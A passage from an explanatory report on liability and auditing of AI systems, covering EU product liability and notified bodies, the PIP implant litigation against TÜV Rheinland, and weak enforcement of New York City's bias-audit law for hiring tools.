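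The provider is also the first party a victim would normally sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, even if it was not careless. A patient harmed by a defective diagnostic tool could therefore sue its manufacturer even if the tool had a CE marking.

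The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. The applicant who missed out on a job because of the CV tool would have to rely on discrimination law, usually against the employer. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make some claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

The reviewer's liability is less clear. The Product Liability Directive doesn't make notified bodies liable for the products they certify, so victims have to sue under national negligence law. A notified body can be fined under the AI Act if it breaches its duties, but the money doesn't go to victims. An ethical inspection team would probably be harder to sue, since it issues no certificate and tells the owner that its advice isn't binding.

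Article 31 requires notified bodies to have "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself, but it doesn't set a minimum amount. A small body could have insurance that covers ordinary mistakes but would be exhausted by claims over one widely used product. This has already been a problem with medical devices.

### The PIP breast implants

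The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that it had been filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The company collapsed, and its founder later went to prison for fraud.

PIP's implants had the CE marking, and its notified body was the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV assessed PIP's quality system and design documents, and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It didn't examine the company's business records or have the implants tested. PIP's founder told police that his staff had hidden the evidence before the visits.

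Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the law on medical devices had required of TÜV.

The EU court ruled in *Schmitt* in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that a body with evidence of a possible problem had to take all steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist partly to protect the people who use the devices. National law determined whether a patient could get compensation from a careless body.

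This ruling led to different results in different countries. Schmitt lost in Germany in June 2017, because the courts there had found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious. French courts disagreed among themselves for years:

- In 2013, the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable.
- In 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment.
- In 2018, France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, set aside the Aix decision and sent the case to Paris.
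- In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent, in a case that involved about 2,700 women.

Many victims turned to TÜV because PIP was insolvent and its insurance covered only harm that occurred in France. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, or €60 million in total. A large certifier can probably survive an order like that, but a new firm that specialises in AI might not, and the victims would then depend on its insurance.

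*Schmitt* concerned the old device law, but a court could reason similarly about the AI Act, which also aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act gives notified bodies better tools than TÜV used, including access to the data and the power to run their own tests. But Annex VII doesn't require any of the periodic audits to be unannounced, so a company that sells face recognition to stadiums may always know when its notified body is coming. Lawmakers made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices after the PIP scandal, so AI devices assessed under medical device law should get them.

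It is also easier to secretly swap software than silicone. The stadium company could get a certificate for one model and then supply customers with a cheaper one, without leaving physical evidence, such as barrels of gel, for an inspector to find. A notified body would have to compare the certified version with the one running in a stadium, preferably without warning the company.

### New York City's law on bias audits

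PIP was a case of fraud, which any certifier might miss. New York City's experience with hiring tools is better evidence of what happens when a law requires audits but hardly anyone enforces it. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool.

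The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or how often it gives them above-average scores. Dividing a group's rate by the highest rate of any group gives an "impact ratio", like the 0.67 for women in the CV example. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although it might then lose a discrimination case.

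*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large check on what employers did. In October and November 2023, a group of 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of those that typically hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each employer, but didn't submit applications.

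| | Employers | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't prove that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have emailed its notice after someone applied, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions.

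The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one employer's behaviour. Whether this helped applicants is less clear, because the people who replaced the tool might have been more biased.

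Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the American rule of thumb for possible discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer in the sample had removed a report with two low ratios before the students began their search.

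An employer with a bad audit result could save money by breaking the law and withholding the audit. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the study puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might provide the evidence for it. Without a minimum ratio or serious enforcement, the audits that employers publish will tend to be favourable.

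In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what the audits contained. Collecting 116 audits published up to early November 2024 took them hundreds of hours, because the city kept no central register and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Missing data was one serious weakness. Many applicants don't state their sex or ethnic group, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that the results for these applicants could often push a tool below the 0.8 threshold. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.8. If another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would fall to 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio to 0.67.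 This is the worst case, but an auditor who omits these applicants can't rule it out.

### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The reviewers interviewed officials, read their procedures and made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

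The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the auditors' independence, the data and methods, the audits' quality and how companies had published them. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

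Researchers had already identified these companies as having published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none. It does show that the department missed problems even where it had a report to read. The 17 were only potential violations, though, and nobody had fully investigated them.

*Null Compliance* claims that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller concluded that the department could act on its own initiative but rarely did. The comptroller's reading seems more likely to be correct, because the department had reviewed those 32 companies after finding them in publications. The department also defended its reliance on complaints by citing a lack of resources, not of legal power.

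The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and more help from technical experts. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that it declined to find out why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. Those were probably the most important recommendations, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

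Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools, although many of the department's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions.

The AI Act avoids some of New York's mistakes. Its fines can be much higher, and a provider that claims the exception for minor tasks has to register the system, which creates a public record. But there is no such record when a company decides its software doesn't belong in Annex III. New York required employers to publish test results, whereas a provider in the EU keeps most of its evidence in its own files. If European authorities also wait for complaints, they will probably see even less than New York did.

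### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of voluntary reviews often call them "ethics washing", meaning that a company uses ethical language to look responsible without changing what it does. An owner can invite respected academics to inspect its system, mention them in its publicity and ignore their advice. Critics could make a similar complaint about the White House accord, which carries no penalties.

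Defenders of ethical inspections reply that inspectors find problems no law requires anyone to look for, such as the use of AI where something else would work better. Vetter and colleagues also found that owners were more willing to look beyond narrow compliance because the inspections were voluntary and non-binding. If an inspector could order a hospital to shut down its system, the hospital's staff would presumably be more careful about what they said in the workshops.

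The inspectors in Copenhagen asked whether the tool helped anyone, which the AI Act doesn't require of a system that isn't a medical device. The question was worth asking even though the emergency service was free to ignore them. But the answer helps patients only if someone acts on it, and there is little evidence that owners of deployed systems do. An owner that wants credit for an inspection should therefore have to say what it changed afterwards.

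A legal requirement can make a weak audit look more respectable than a voluntary one, because people assume that the government has checked it. Gerchick and colleagues note that early news reports described New York's law as requiring companies to prove that their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, although an employer could comply by publishing an audit that showed bias. The city checked 32 companies and overlooked most of what the comptroller later found.
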